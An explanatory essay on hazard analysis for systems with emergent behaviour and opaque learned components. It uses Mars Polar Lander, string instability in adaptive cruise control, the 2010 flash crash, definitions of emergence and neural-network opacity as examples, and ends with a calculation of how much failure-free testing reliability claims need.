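# Hazard analysis of emergent system behaviour and of opaque learned components

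## What does a hazard analysis need to know about a system?

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering in which engineers work out, before an accident, how a system such as an aircraft, chemical plant, railway or car could cause harm. They list the dangerous conditions and the ways each could arise, and designers use the list to change the design, add safeguards or restrict how the system may operate. The older methods suited electromechanical systems, whose designers could think through most of the ways the parts would affect each other. Software has since made the work harder by letting engineers connect far more parts, which can interact in ways nobody worked out in advance. Some parts are now neural networks, which add to the difficulty because their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a designer wrote.

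### Losses, hazards and failures

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system must prevent, such as death, injury or serious damage. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches a method called STPA, also count a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data if someone with a stake in the system finds it unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. The distinction matters because designers control only some of the factors that determine whether people get hurt. In the handbook's example, engineers at a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the nearest city lies, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. On a motorway, a collision is a loss, and a car that follows another too closely to stop in time is in a hazardous state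 even if the car in front never brakes.

A hazard is a state of the whole system, so Leveson and Thomas treat "brake failure" as a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. They warn that analysts who start from such causes easily overlook less obvious ones. For example, working brakes that engage a second late can lead to the same hazard.

A component is any part that the analyst chooses to treat as a unit, such as a valve, a sensor, a computer program or sometimes a human operator. Its specification sets out what it must do and under what conditions. A component fails when it does not do what its specification requires, which is a narrower meaning of "fail" than the everyday one. In her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and co-author of the handbook, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes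 did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions, so a highly reliable component can still be unsafe if its specification is unsafe.

A system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable, as with NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in December 1999. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the likely sequence. Each of the three landing legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might overturn. The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs swung out during the descent. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not describe it. The software probably registered the false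 signal as a landing and shut the engines down at 40 metres, when it began using the sensor data. The lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. In Leveson's reading, the legs and the software both met their specifications, and the fault lay in a design that did not account for the legs' effect on the software.

This is a reconstruction, because the lander sent back no data from the descent, but JPL's review board had little doubt about it in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (JPL is the NASA laboratory that managed the mission). It is less clear whether the software met its specification. A separate team, whose findings appear in SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, found no requirement to clear spurious signals before using the sensor data to determine that the lander was down. Yet Leveson notes that the software had to protect against a premature touchdown signal,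 and the JPL board wrote that it "did not behave in the manner intended". There seems to have been a general requirement that covered the case but no specific one. Anyone who gives weight to the general requirement will call this a component failure. It is still a fair illustration, since a programmer could have followed every detailed requirement and produced the same crash, but it is less clear-cut than Leveson makes it, and it shows how much the word "failure" depends on the quality of the specification.

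The opposite case, in which a part fails but the system stays safe, is more familiar. In the air brakes that Leveson and Thomas describe, air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a line breaks and the pressure drops, the brakes come on by themselves. Engineers call such a design fail-safe, although how safe it is depends on the surroundings. A lorry that stops dead in a depot endangers nobody, but it may endanger people if it stops dead in the fast lane. Leveson makes a similar point about a gun in a column for Communications of the ACM. The gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is far more dangerous in the mall.

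### Two accounts of how accidents happen

Every method of hazard analysis rests on a view of what causes accidents, and two views have shaped the field. One is the failure account, in which a loss is the end of a chain of events that starts when a part fails. The usual example is a pressurised tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure bursts the tank, and fragments injure someone. Engineers prevent the loss by breaking the chain. They coat the metal or make it thicker, fit a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, or lower the pressure as the tank ages.

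This account is attractive in practice because it yields numbers. If a loss requires two failures, each with a one in a thousand chance, the chance of both is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. Leveson and Thomas cite a passenger aircraft with lithium-ion batteries whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing the smoke from such a malfunction, but the malfunction cut that system's power. More generally, they argue that studying parts one at a time gives the right answer for the whole system only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system, there are no feedback loops between the parts, and the analyst can examine interactions in pairs and combine the results. They accept that these conditions held, or held closely enough, for the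 electromechanical systems engineers used to build.

On the control account, a system stays safe as long as controls keep its behaviour within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well, and an accident means that those controls were inadequate. A controller, which can be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process, receives feedback about the process's state, and uses its model of that state to choose the next command. Leveson argues in her Communications of the ACM column that accidents most often arise when the model does not match the actual state.

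A landing in Moscow in 2012, another of the handbook's cases, shows the kind of accident she has in mind. The aircraft, a Tupolev, had thrust reversers, which slow a plane on the runway but are dangerous if they open in the air. The design therefore kept them shut until switches registered weight on the wheels. The touchdown was soft, there was a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to open as they always had and quickly called for high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a road embankment. It is hard to find a broken part in this accident. The control logic kept the reversers shut, as it should for an aircraft still in flight, and the high engine power would have helped slow the aircraft if the reversers had been open.

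A broken part is one way to lose control of a process, so the control account includes the failure account as a special case. Leveson and Thomas conclude that methods built on control can include all the results of the older ones. That is sound as a statement about the two definitions, but a team drawing control loops could still miss a corroding tank. Leveson grants in *Engineering a Safer World* that designing against failures works well for simple physical systems like the tank.

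### Two inputs to every analysis

Whichever account an analyst prefers, hazard analysis needs the same two inputs. One is a description of how each part behaves, including what it does with what it receives, how fast, within what limits, and how it can break. The other is a description of how the parts are connected, including connections that no engineer drew as a wire, such as a shared power supply or stretch of road. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, says that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of every aspect of the system.

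Before the Mars Polar Lander tried to land, analysts had identified the connection between its touchdown sensors and its engine, but they lacked an accurate description of how the software would behave. After its sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost at Mars in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to look for ways the landing could go wrong. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to its possible causes. According to the JPL board, the tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, which is probably what destroyed the lander, but the prime contractor, Lockheed Martin, had described the software's design and testing in a way that left the experts with no concerns. The testing had missed the problem. The touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during the system test, so the false signals never appeared,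 and nobody repeated the test with the right wiring, according to the independent team's findings in SpaceNews.

Emergent behaviour and opacity affect different inputs to a hazard analysis. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact and that no single part accounts for. It is a problem with the description of connections, because an analyst may know exactly what every part does and which part feeds which, and still not know what the connected parts will do together over time. A component is opaque when an analyst cannot derive its behaviour, and the reasons for it, from its internal design. The analysis then lacks a description of what that component does, even if the diagram of connections is perfect.

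Five established methods recur in the literature on both problems. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part can fail and trace each failure to its effect on the system. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to each flow in a design and asks what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts model the system as controllers and controlled processes and look for control actions that create hazards. In the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), they study how ordinary variation in several activities can combine into a hazard. Leveson and Thomas class FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP as failure-based methods, with the qualification that a HAZOP team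 starts from deviations rather than failures, and base STPA on the control account. FRAM also covers interactions but does not require a controller.

### A motorway of automated cars

Both problems can occur in one system. Suppose that every car on a motorway drives itself, and that a conventional cruise controller and a learned detector govern each car's speed.

The cruise controller receives the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars. It calculates the gap it should keep from a rule that a designer wrote down, such as 2 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the required gap is 47 metres. If the actual gap is shorter, the controller slows the car gently, and if it is longer, the controller lets the car speed up to a set limit. The design documents contain the rule, its values and the designer's reasons for choosing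 them. An engineer can use the rule to work out what the controller will do in a given situation. For example, at 25 metres per second with 30 metres of clear road, the required gap is 39.5 metres, so the car will slow down.

The detector is meant to recognise a stationary vehicle, a person or a fallen load in the car's path from camera images and trigger emergency braking, which overrides the cruise controller and is much harsher than the controller's own braking. No designer could write a rule for recognising these obstacles based on the brightness of individual pixels, so the detector is a neural network, a learned component.

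A neural network is a long sequence of simple calculations whose results depend on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one to recognise objects, developers start with a collection of images in which people have drawn a box round each object and labelled it. The weights start out more or less at random, so the network's first answers are worthless. A training program compares each answer with the human label and computes a number, E, for how wrong the answer was. For every weight w, it then calculates how E would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that reduces E. The new value is w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times, until the errors are small. The developers chose the images, the layout of the network and the way of measuring error, but the training program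 set the weights, so nobody can go through the finished network and write beside each weight what it is for, as the designer of the cruise controller could for the 1.5 seconds.

A learned component has data in place of a written design. According to the National Academies committee, the data specify what counts as correct, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs outside the data, developers have to assume that similar images will get similar answers. The network may also have learned something they never intended. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Labelling mistakes, such as a box that an annotator forgot to draw, can also do damage.

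On this motorway, the loss to prevent is a collision, and the main hazard is a car that is too close to the one ahead to stop in time. An analyst has the complete rule for every car's cruise controller, but no car's documents describe how a line of forty cars will behave when the first one slows. The design shows the detector as a single arrow from the camera to the brakes, and no document describes what it will do when a low sun strikes a wet road.

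## When does a hazard come from the interaction of parts?

An engineer can work out what the line of forty cars will do from the rule for one of them. The required gap, 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, is only part of that rule, because the designer must also fix how hard the car brakes or accelerates when the gap is wrong. Suppose the design documents give this formula, in metres and seconds:

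acceleration = 0.05 × (actual gap − required gap) + 0.27 × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

This controller gradually corrects any error in the gap when the car ahead holds a steady speed. Problems arise when the car ahead changes speed and many more cars follow behind.

### How a small slowdown grows

Suppose the car ahead slows by 2 metres per second and stays at the new speed. The required gap shrinks by 3 metres, because a car travelling 2 metres per second slower covers 3 metres less in 1.5 seconds. The follower closes in on the leader while it slows down. If it has closed in by no more than 3 metres when the two speeds match, it can settle at the new gap. If it has closed in by more, it is too close and has to drop below the leader's speed to fall back. The next car behind then faces a bigger slowdown than the follower did and overshoots in the same way.

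If each car multiplies the slowdown by a factor g, the nth follower slows by gⁿ times the original amount. With g = 1.1, a slowdown of 2 metres per second grows to 2.2 at the first follower, 5.2 at the tenth and about 13.5 at the twentieth. With g = 0.9, it shrinks to 0.24 by the twentieth. With g = 1.1, the formula gives the 29th follower a slowdown of more than 30 metres per second, the speed of the whole line, so in practice cars towards the back come to a stop. The hazard on this motorway is that, before then, some car may need to brake harder than its cruise controller can, and so get closer to the car ahead than the formula allows for.

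Traffic engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews the research on adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a car's distance from the one ahead. It gives a general condition for string stability, b² − c² ≥ 2a, where a is how strongly a car's acceleration responds to the gap ahead, b to the car's own speed, and c to the speed of the car ahead.

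To apply this to the motorway, write T for the time gap (1.5 seconds), k₁ for the weight on the gap error (0.05) and k₂ for the weight on the speed difference (0.27). Then a = k₁ and c = k₂. A car's own speed enters the formula twice, through the required gap and through the speed difference, so b = −(k₁T + k₂). Squaring, subtracting and dividing by k₁ leaves

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

The line is therefore stable if the cars leave enough time between them and respond strongly enough. For the controller above, the left side is 0.92, less than half the value needed for stability. The same formula gives g, which is highest, at about 1.1, when the cars gently speed up and slow down in a cycle that repeats about every 43 seconds. A single slowdown is a mixture of slow and fast waves, so a real line would not follow 1.1ⁿ exactly, but the slow waves would still grow.

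The designer could make the line stable by increasing the 0.27 coefficient to 0.63, but the ride would be jerkier. Lengthening the time gap to just over 2.9 seconds would also make the line stable, but the required gap at 30 metres per second would grow from 47 metres to about 90, and the road would carry far fewer cars. Sensor delays, which this calculation leaves out, make stability harder to achieve.

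### Tests of cars on sale

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove set patterns of speed changes while a test car followed under cruise control, and satellite receivers tracked both cars over more than 1,200 miles. They did not have the manufacturers' code, so they fitted a formula of the same form as the one above, with an added sensor delay, to the recorded movements. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance the driver could choose. Even without the delay, the left side of the condition, which should be at least 2, comes to between 0.30 and 0.89, and it is higher at the longer setting for every car.

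They then tested this directly with seven identical saloons, which followed a lead car at 50 miles per hour with cruise control on its shortest setting. When the lead car slowed to 44, each follower slowed more than the one in front of it. The last slowed by about 25 miles per hour, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system handed control back to the driver. A slowdown that grows from 6 to 25 miles per hour over seven cars grows by about 23% per car, so the 10% on the imaginary motorway is not extreme.

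The two-car tests were enough to show that the line of eight cars was unstable, but they underestimated the slowdown and did not predict that a driver would suddenly have to take over. When Gunter and colleagues simulated the eight cars with the formula they had fitted to the two-car tests, the slowdown grew to only 21 miles per hour, and no cruise control switched off.

In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) had ten cars of various makes follow a lead vehicle at low speed on a Hungarian test track, and again found string instability. Nobody crashed, but a driver or the automatic emergency braking intervened several times. Some of those interventions may have been overcautious, as Ciuffo and colleagues point out, so they are weak evidence of how close the cars came to a collision. Korbmacher and colleagues describe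 a test in which seven cars drove almost 500 kilometres together on public roads. Lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds oscillated.

Cruise control does not always make traffic worse. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a line of moderate length can damp some disturbances even if its cars are string unstable. Human drivers are unstable too. In a 2008 experiment, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam with nothing in their way. Nobody has settled whether commercial systems do better or worse than people. Gunter and colleagues thought they might do better, while Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that they often do worse.

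The instability is also avoidable. Cars that exchange messages have been string stable in tests, and *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) argues that in many situations each car only needs to track the two cars ahead by radar. Korbmacher and colleagues think manufacturers have put a smooth ride first, which makes the cars slow to respond. Manufacturers had little reason to do otherwise because, according to Ciuffo and colleagues, regulators treated cruise control as a comfort feature under the driver's supervision, and vehicle rules do not usually cover effects on traffic. A car that amplifies slowdowns can therefore meet every requirement that applies to it.

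### Is the instability emergent?

Most people would call a wave that runs through a line of working cars emergent, but several of the published definitions exclude it.

The strictest definition considered here, if taken literally, comes from safety engineers. Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, call a system complex if it has emergent behaviours that "would not be predicted based on knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone". The instability does not meet this definition, because the calculation above used only the parts and their interactions. Yet their own examples of a complex system's sudden changes include stop-start traffic on motorways. They probably mean behaviour that people would not foresee in practice. That is closer to what worries a safety engineer, but it makes emergence depend on the observer. The instability would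 stop being emergent once somebody did the algebra, even though the cars would be no safer.

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a test for emergence that does not depend on what anyone knows. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a state of the whole system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rules step by step. "Weak" distinguishes this from a stronger idea, which Bedau finds "uncomfortably like magic", that the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts at all.

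His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. Some patterns are predictable without simulation, such as a square block of four living cells, which never changes. But the R pentomino, a pattern of only five cells, throws off debris in all directions, and as far as anyone knows the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

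By Bedau's test the cars' instability is not emergent either, because one inequality reveals it. The later course of the same wave may still be emergent. Once some cars reach their braking limits, others switch off their cruise control and drivers cut in from the next lane, there may well be no shortcut to predicting where the line stops or which car comes too close. It is also hard to know whether a given behaviour is emergent by this test, because, as Bedau accepts, there is usually no proof that a shortcut does not exist, although he thinks experience with simulations is good evidence. Philosophers have questioned the test itself. *Emergence and Simulation* (2009) discusses whether one can draw a clear line between simulating a result and deriving it in some other way, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that the definition can only be about the limits of knowledge,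 which Bedau denies.

The bigger problem for hazard analysis is that Bedau's distinction has little to do with danger. A hazard that a short calculation would have revealed is just as dangerous if the designer never did the calculation.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, has a definition that does cover the cars. In its *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, emergent properties come from interactions between elements and "cannot be attributed to any single element". They may surprise the designers, but they don't have to. The fault does lie partly in each controller, since g depends on the controller's settings and a better controller would cure the problem. Gunter and colleagues diagnosed the instability with only two cars at a time. But one car that slows by 2.2 metres per second when the car ahead slows by 2 endangers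 nobody. The danger needs a long line of such cars, each adding only a little to the slowdown. Changing one car can also help the others. In a circular-track experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues cite, one car out of 21 with a suitable controller made the whole flow noticeably smoother.

Leveson goes further than the IET, arguing that safety itself is emergent. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her view to AI systems. On this view, their safety depends on the combination of the technology, the people who use it and the institutions around it. *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, takes the same position. This is a good reason to look for hazards in the whole system, but it does not help an analyst sort them, because it applies to every hazard. A corroding tank is dangerous only if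 somebody is near enough to be hit by the fragments, so its safety is emergent in Leveson's sense even though the hazard is caused by one weak piece of metal.

The definition given earlier, under which no single part accounts for the behaviour, is close to the IET's. It includes the cars because it covers hazards that an engineer could miss after checking every part against its specification. Somebody has to look for these hazards whether finding them takes a line of algebra or a month of simulation, though the difficulty affects the choice of method. The definition's drawback is that it is broad and leaves room for argument when one part contributes much more than the rest, as the Mars Polar Lander's software may have done.

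### A market crash without a broken part

Burton and colleagues use the term "systemic failure" for harm that starts in the interactions between parts, or between the system and its surroundings. A faulty part may contribute to the harm but is not enough to explain it. The line of cars is a simple example because every car is the same and the disturbance travels only from front to back. In the flash crash, the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, the parts differed from each other and formed a loop.

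The staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. That afternoon a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. Such a rule is based on the idea that heavy trading means plenty of buyers, so a large sale will not move the price much.

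Many of the first buyers were high-frequency trading firms, whose programs hold contracts only briefly. These firms then sold largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades counted as trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few investors wanted to buy and keep the contracts. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

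On this account, no program had to malfunction. The selling program followed its rule, and the trading firms' programs bought and resold quickly, as they were meant to. The danger came from their interaction, because trading volume no longer indicated willing buyers once the buyers were mostly reselling to each other. The selling rule was not a learned component. The trading firms' programs are not public, and some may have contained parts fitted to data, but the loop requires only that they resold quickly.

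CME Group, which owns the exchange, disputed the regulators' claim that the fund's order could have had such an effect. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. If they were right, deliberate manipulation added to the pressure, though the loop between selling and volume could still have made the crash worse.

### "Emergent" abilities of AI models

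In AI research, "emergent" often has another meaning. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This definition compares models of different sizes, whereas the examples of the cars and the market compare a whole system with its parts. If developers replaced the motorway's detector with a much larger network and it began to recognise a police officer's hand signals, that might be an emergent ability in this sense, even in a car driving alone on an empty road.

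Some of these sudden gains may come from the way researchers measure them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look like a jump. For example, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get a ten-digit answer right about 0.1% of the time, while a model that gets each digit right 90% of the time will succeed about 35% of the time. Even if they are right, the larger model can do something that the smaller one almost never could, and the analyst needs to know about it. But this change happens within one component, so a diagram of how the detector connects to the brakes and the other cars would not reveal it.

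## What makes a learned component opaque to safety analysis?

The instability of the forty cars followed from one formula with a few numbers. An analyst has no such formula for predicting when the detector will miss a parked lorry. The analyst can inspect every weight in the network, but reading them does not show when a miss will occur.

### What opacity means

Philosophers came to the problem of opacity through computer simulations, which had grown too long to check by hand. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that bear on whether to trust the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person.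 A cruise controller, for example, is opaque to a passenger but not to its designer.

Humphreys is writing about whole simulations, including those that Bedau called weakly emergent, where a pattern appears only when the program runs. By that standard, a simulation of the motorway would be opaque even if every car in it followed a readable formula. Hazard analysis needs a narrower notion that applies to one component at a time, so the definition given earlier refers to a component's internal design.

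It also needs more than access to the parts. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2024 article, remarks that in a sense such networks are not opaque at all. In one such sense, an engineer with the weights could in principle work out the detector's answer to any one image by hand. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and treats opacity as a tendency to resist understanding as well as knowledge, which fits the detector better.

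The analyst has to understand how the component behaves across whole classes of situations. The cruise controller takes in three numbers, and its formula shows that, at any speed, a shorter gap means less acceleration or harder braking. A detector that uses a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel camera, with three colour values per pixel, takes in 3 million numbers. Calculating its output for one image by hand does not show what it will output for the next, and there are too many possible images to check them all. Even a 20 by 20 grid of black or white pixels has about 10¹²⁰ possible patterns.

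The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). A company may keep its algorithm secret, people may lack the expertise to read it, or the way machine learning works may not match the way people reason. Machine learning adjusts a great many numbers at once to fit data, while people reason in steps and use concepts they can name. A car maker can overcome secrecy with a contract and lack of expertise by hiring specialists. Secrecy alone can be a fairly small obstacle, since Gunter and colleagues found the instability of commercial cruise controls without seeing the code. The mismatch matters most here because it affects even the detector's own developers.

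Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning is independent of the observer's limits. A safety team can leave that dispute open because it must work with the analysts who exist. Humphreys's reference to time matters more in practice, because a component that nobody can interpret today may become interpretable. Interpretability researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this is still some way from the understanding that safety work needs.

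### Opacity and the missing specification

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) treats opacity, meaning that a component's internal logic is hard to read, as a separate obstacle from the lack of a specification, which arises when the task itself is hard to specify. The two are easy to confuse because most neural networks in cars have both problems.

Recognising a pedestrian is a task that is hard to specify. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair may not fit that description. An object more than eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but that rules out very little. A rule that mentions legs and arms needs further rules for recognising them, which are just as hard to write. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) point out in *Hazard Contribution Modes of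 Machine Learning Components* that this difficulty of specification is often the reason for using machine learning.

Salay and Czarnecki would therefore require conventional programming wherever a complete specification is possible. They think one is possible for "detect obstacles within 10 meters", given suitable sensors such as radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). But 10 metres is not enough on the motorway, where a car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop. At that range, it has to tell a fallen load from a plastic bag, or it will sometimes brake hard for a bag with another car 47 metres behind.

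A component can lack a specification without being opaque. One example is a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose developers trained one to trigger the brakes based on an object's measured width, height and speed. The training program would pick the questions and cut-off values from labelled examples, so nobody would have specified what counts as an obstacle. But an engineer could still read the tree. If one branch ignored everything narrower than 40 centimetres, she would see that the car might not brake for a person standing side-on. Salay and Czarnecki make the same point about a pedestrian detector, arguing that a reader can spot bad logic without a specification because everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like. They add that trees become harder to read as the number of inputs grows, so a tree that asked about millions of pixels might be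 little easier to read than a neural network.

A component can also have a complete specification and still be unreadable. If developers trained a neural network to copy the cruise controller's formula, testers could check any output against the formula, but the weights would be as unreadable as the detector's.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the software methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, still apply when a component has no specification or is unreadable. They gave more weight to the methods that the standard recommends more strongly. If a component is readable but has no specification, about half of the verification methods (such as inspecting a design against its requirements) and half of the testing methods still apply. If it has a specification but is unreadable, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only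 about a quarter of the verification methods do. They do not score a component with both problems, like the detector, but no more methods can apply to it than to a component with only one of the problems. At most, then, about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of each method, and they count methods rather than accidents, but they do show that the two problems affect verification and testing differently.

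### Opacity, randomness and unfamiliar inputs

An opaque component can be deterministic. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the same image gives the same answer every time, apart from small rounding differences on some computers. If developers report that an obstacle detector misses 1% of obstacles, it gave the wrong answer on 1% of the test images, and it would give the same wrong answers if they ran the test again. On the motorway, if one car misses a lorry, other cars with the same software that pass it in the same light will therefore tend to miss it too.

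The behaviour can still look random from outside. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the March 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle across its path. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, the lidar system's label for her alternated between "vehicle" and "other". It then changed to "bicycle", to "unknown" and back to "bicycle". The car had detected her for more than five seconds, but the tracking software never determined where she was going. A fixed network can produce a sequence like this without any randomness, because each sweep of the sensor supplies slightly different data.

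Training is partly random. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) note in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training twice on the same data can produce different networks, which may behave alike but differ greatly internally. An analyst who worked out how one version functions might have to start again with the next.

Failure on unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem from opacity. A detector trained in summer may do badly in snow because of distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data a component receives in use. The National Academies committee traces this mismatch to gaps in the training data, training on simulated scenes, and changes in how common rare cases are. For instance, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may make more errors at one that treats mainly military veterans. Readable components have this problem too. A decision tree trained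 on roads without motorcycles could ignore motorcycles even if its rules are easy to read. An opaque network can also fail on inputs that look familiar. Researchers have made a network give a completely different answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice.

Opacity makes unfamiliar inputs harder to deal with. An engineer can use the cruise controller's formula to work out what it will do at an untested speed, but she cannot tell from the detector's weights which unfamiliar scenes will cause errors. Developers can add a second component that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data, but the committee warns that this will never be perfect either. Networks tend to represent only the image features their training task required, so a new kind of object that differs in some other way may not register as new.

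### What the analyst loses

An analyst who cannot read a component has trouble listing the ways it can fail. FMEA, which Smith and colleagues call a typical analysis at this level, starts with such a list. For a valve, the list comes from the design. The valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and an engineer knows that dirt or corrosion will make it stick.

A learned component is opaque to safety analysis because analysts can list the ways its output may be wrong but not the conditions under which each failure happens. They can easily write down that a detector may miss an obstacle, report one that is not there, or respond too late. But "misses an obstacle" is of little use to a designer who does not know whether to worry about low sun, wet roads or grey lorries. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki doubt that learned components pose a special problem for safety analysis. They argue that training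 can go wrong in ways of its own, but the result is always an incorrect output for some input, which is also how most conventional software fails, so existing methods of failure analysis apply. They are right about the outputs, but analysts still do not know which conditions cause the incorrect ones.

The analyst also cannot trace a safety requirement to the part of a learned component that implements it. In a conventional project, engineers can trace each hazard to a safety requirement, then to a part of the design and the lines of code that implement it. For example, the requirement to keep 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead leads to one number in the cruise controller. Salay and colleagues point out that part of this chain survives in a learned component. Developers can trace "identify pedestrians" back to the hazard, specify what the training data must contain and check that the data comply.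 But no particular weight implements the requirement, so the chain stops at the data. If the detector misses a grey lorry, its developers can add pictures of grey lorries and retrain it, but they cannot tell from the new weights whether they have fixed the fault or what else has changed.

Explanations that a program generates after the fact do not necessarily make a learned component less opaque. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations of the network's actual processing from those that a program has learned to produce by imitating how a person might justify the answer. They argue that the imitations may be easier to follow but cannot support a safety argument.

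Perhaps the most serious loss is the basis for generalising from tests. Multiplied out, the cruise controller's formula is a weighted sum of the gap and the two speeds, plus a constant, so it has four coefficients. An engineer who knows this form from reading the code can confirm all four coefficients with four well-chosen tests, and with them the output for every gap and speed, including those she hasn't tested. The detector's developers can only assume that similar images get similar answers, and the tiny changes that fool networks show that images that look similar to a person can get different answers.

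Mathematical proof offers little help so far. Existing methods cover narrow kinds of change to an image, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby, techniques that guarantee resistance to small changes have not scaled up to a self-driving car's object detector. The National Academies committee concludes that verification is "forced to rely on testing".

### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose that a component fails at a constant average rate of r per hour and that each failure is independent of the others. Divide t hours of testing into n short slices. The chance of a failure in any one slice is about rt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rt) as the slices get shorter. To exclude a failure rate of r or more at 95% confidence, the test must be so long that a component with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

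e^(−rt) ≤ 0.05, which gives t ≥ ln(20)/r, or about 3/r.

| Failure rate to exclude | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 cars driving non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| One per thousand hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| One per million hours | 3 million | 4 months |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 340 years |

A single car would need some 340,000 years of failure-free testing to rule out a failure rate of one per billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate about 115,000 years, or a billion hours, because they require less assurance. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the odds that it will run for another n are roughly even, so a billion hours of testing gives only even odds of a billion more without failure.

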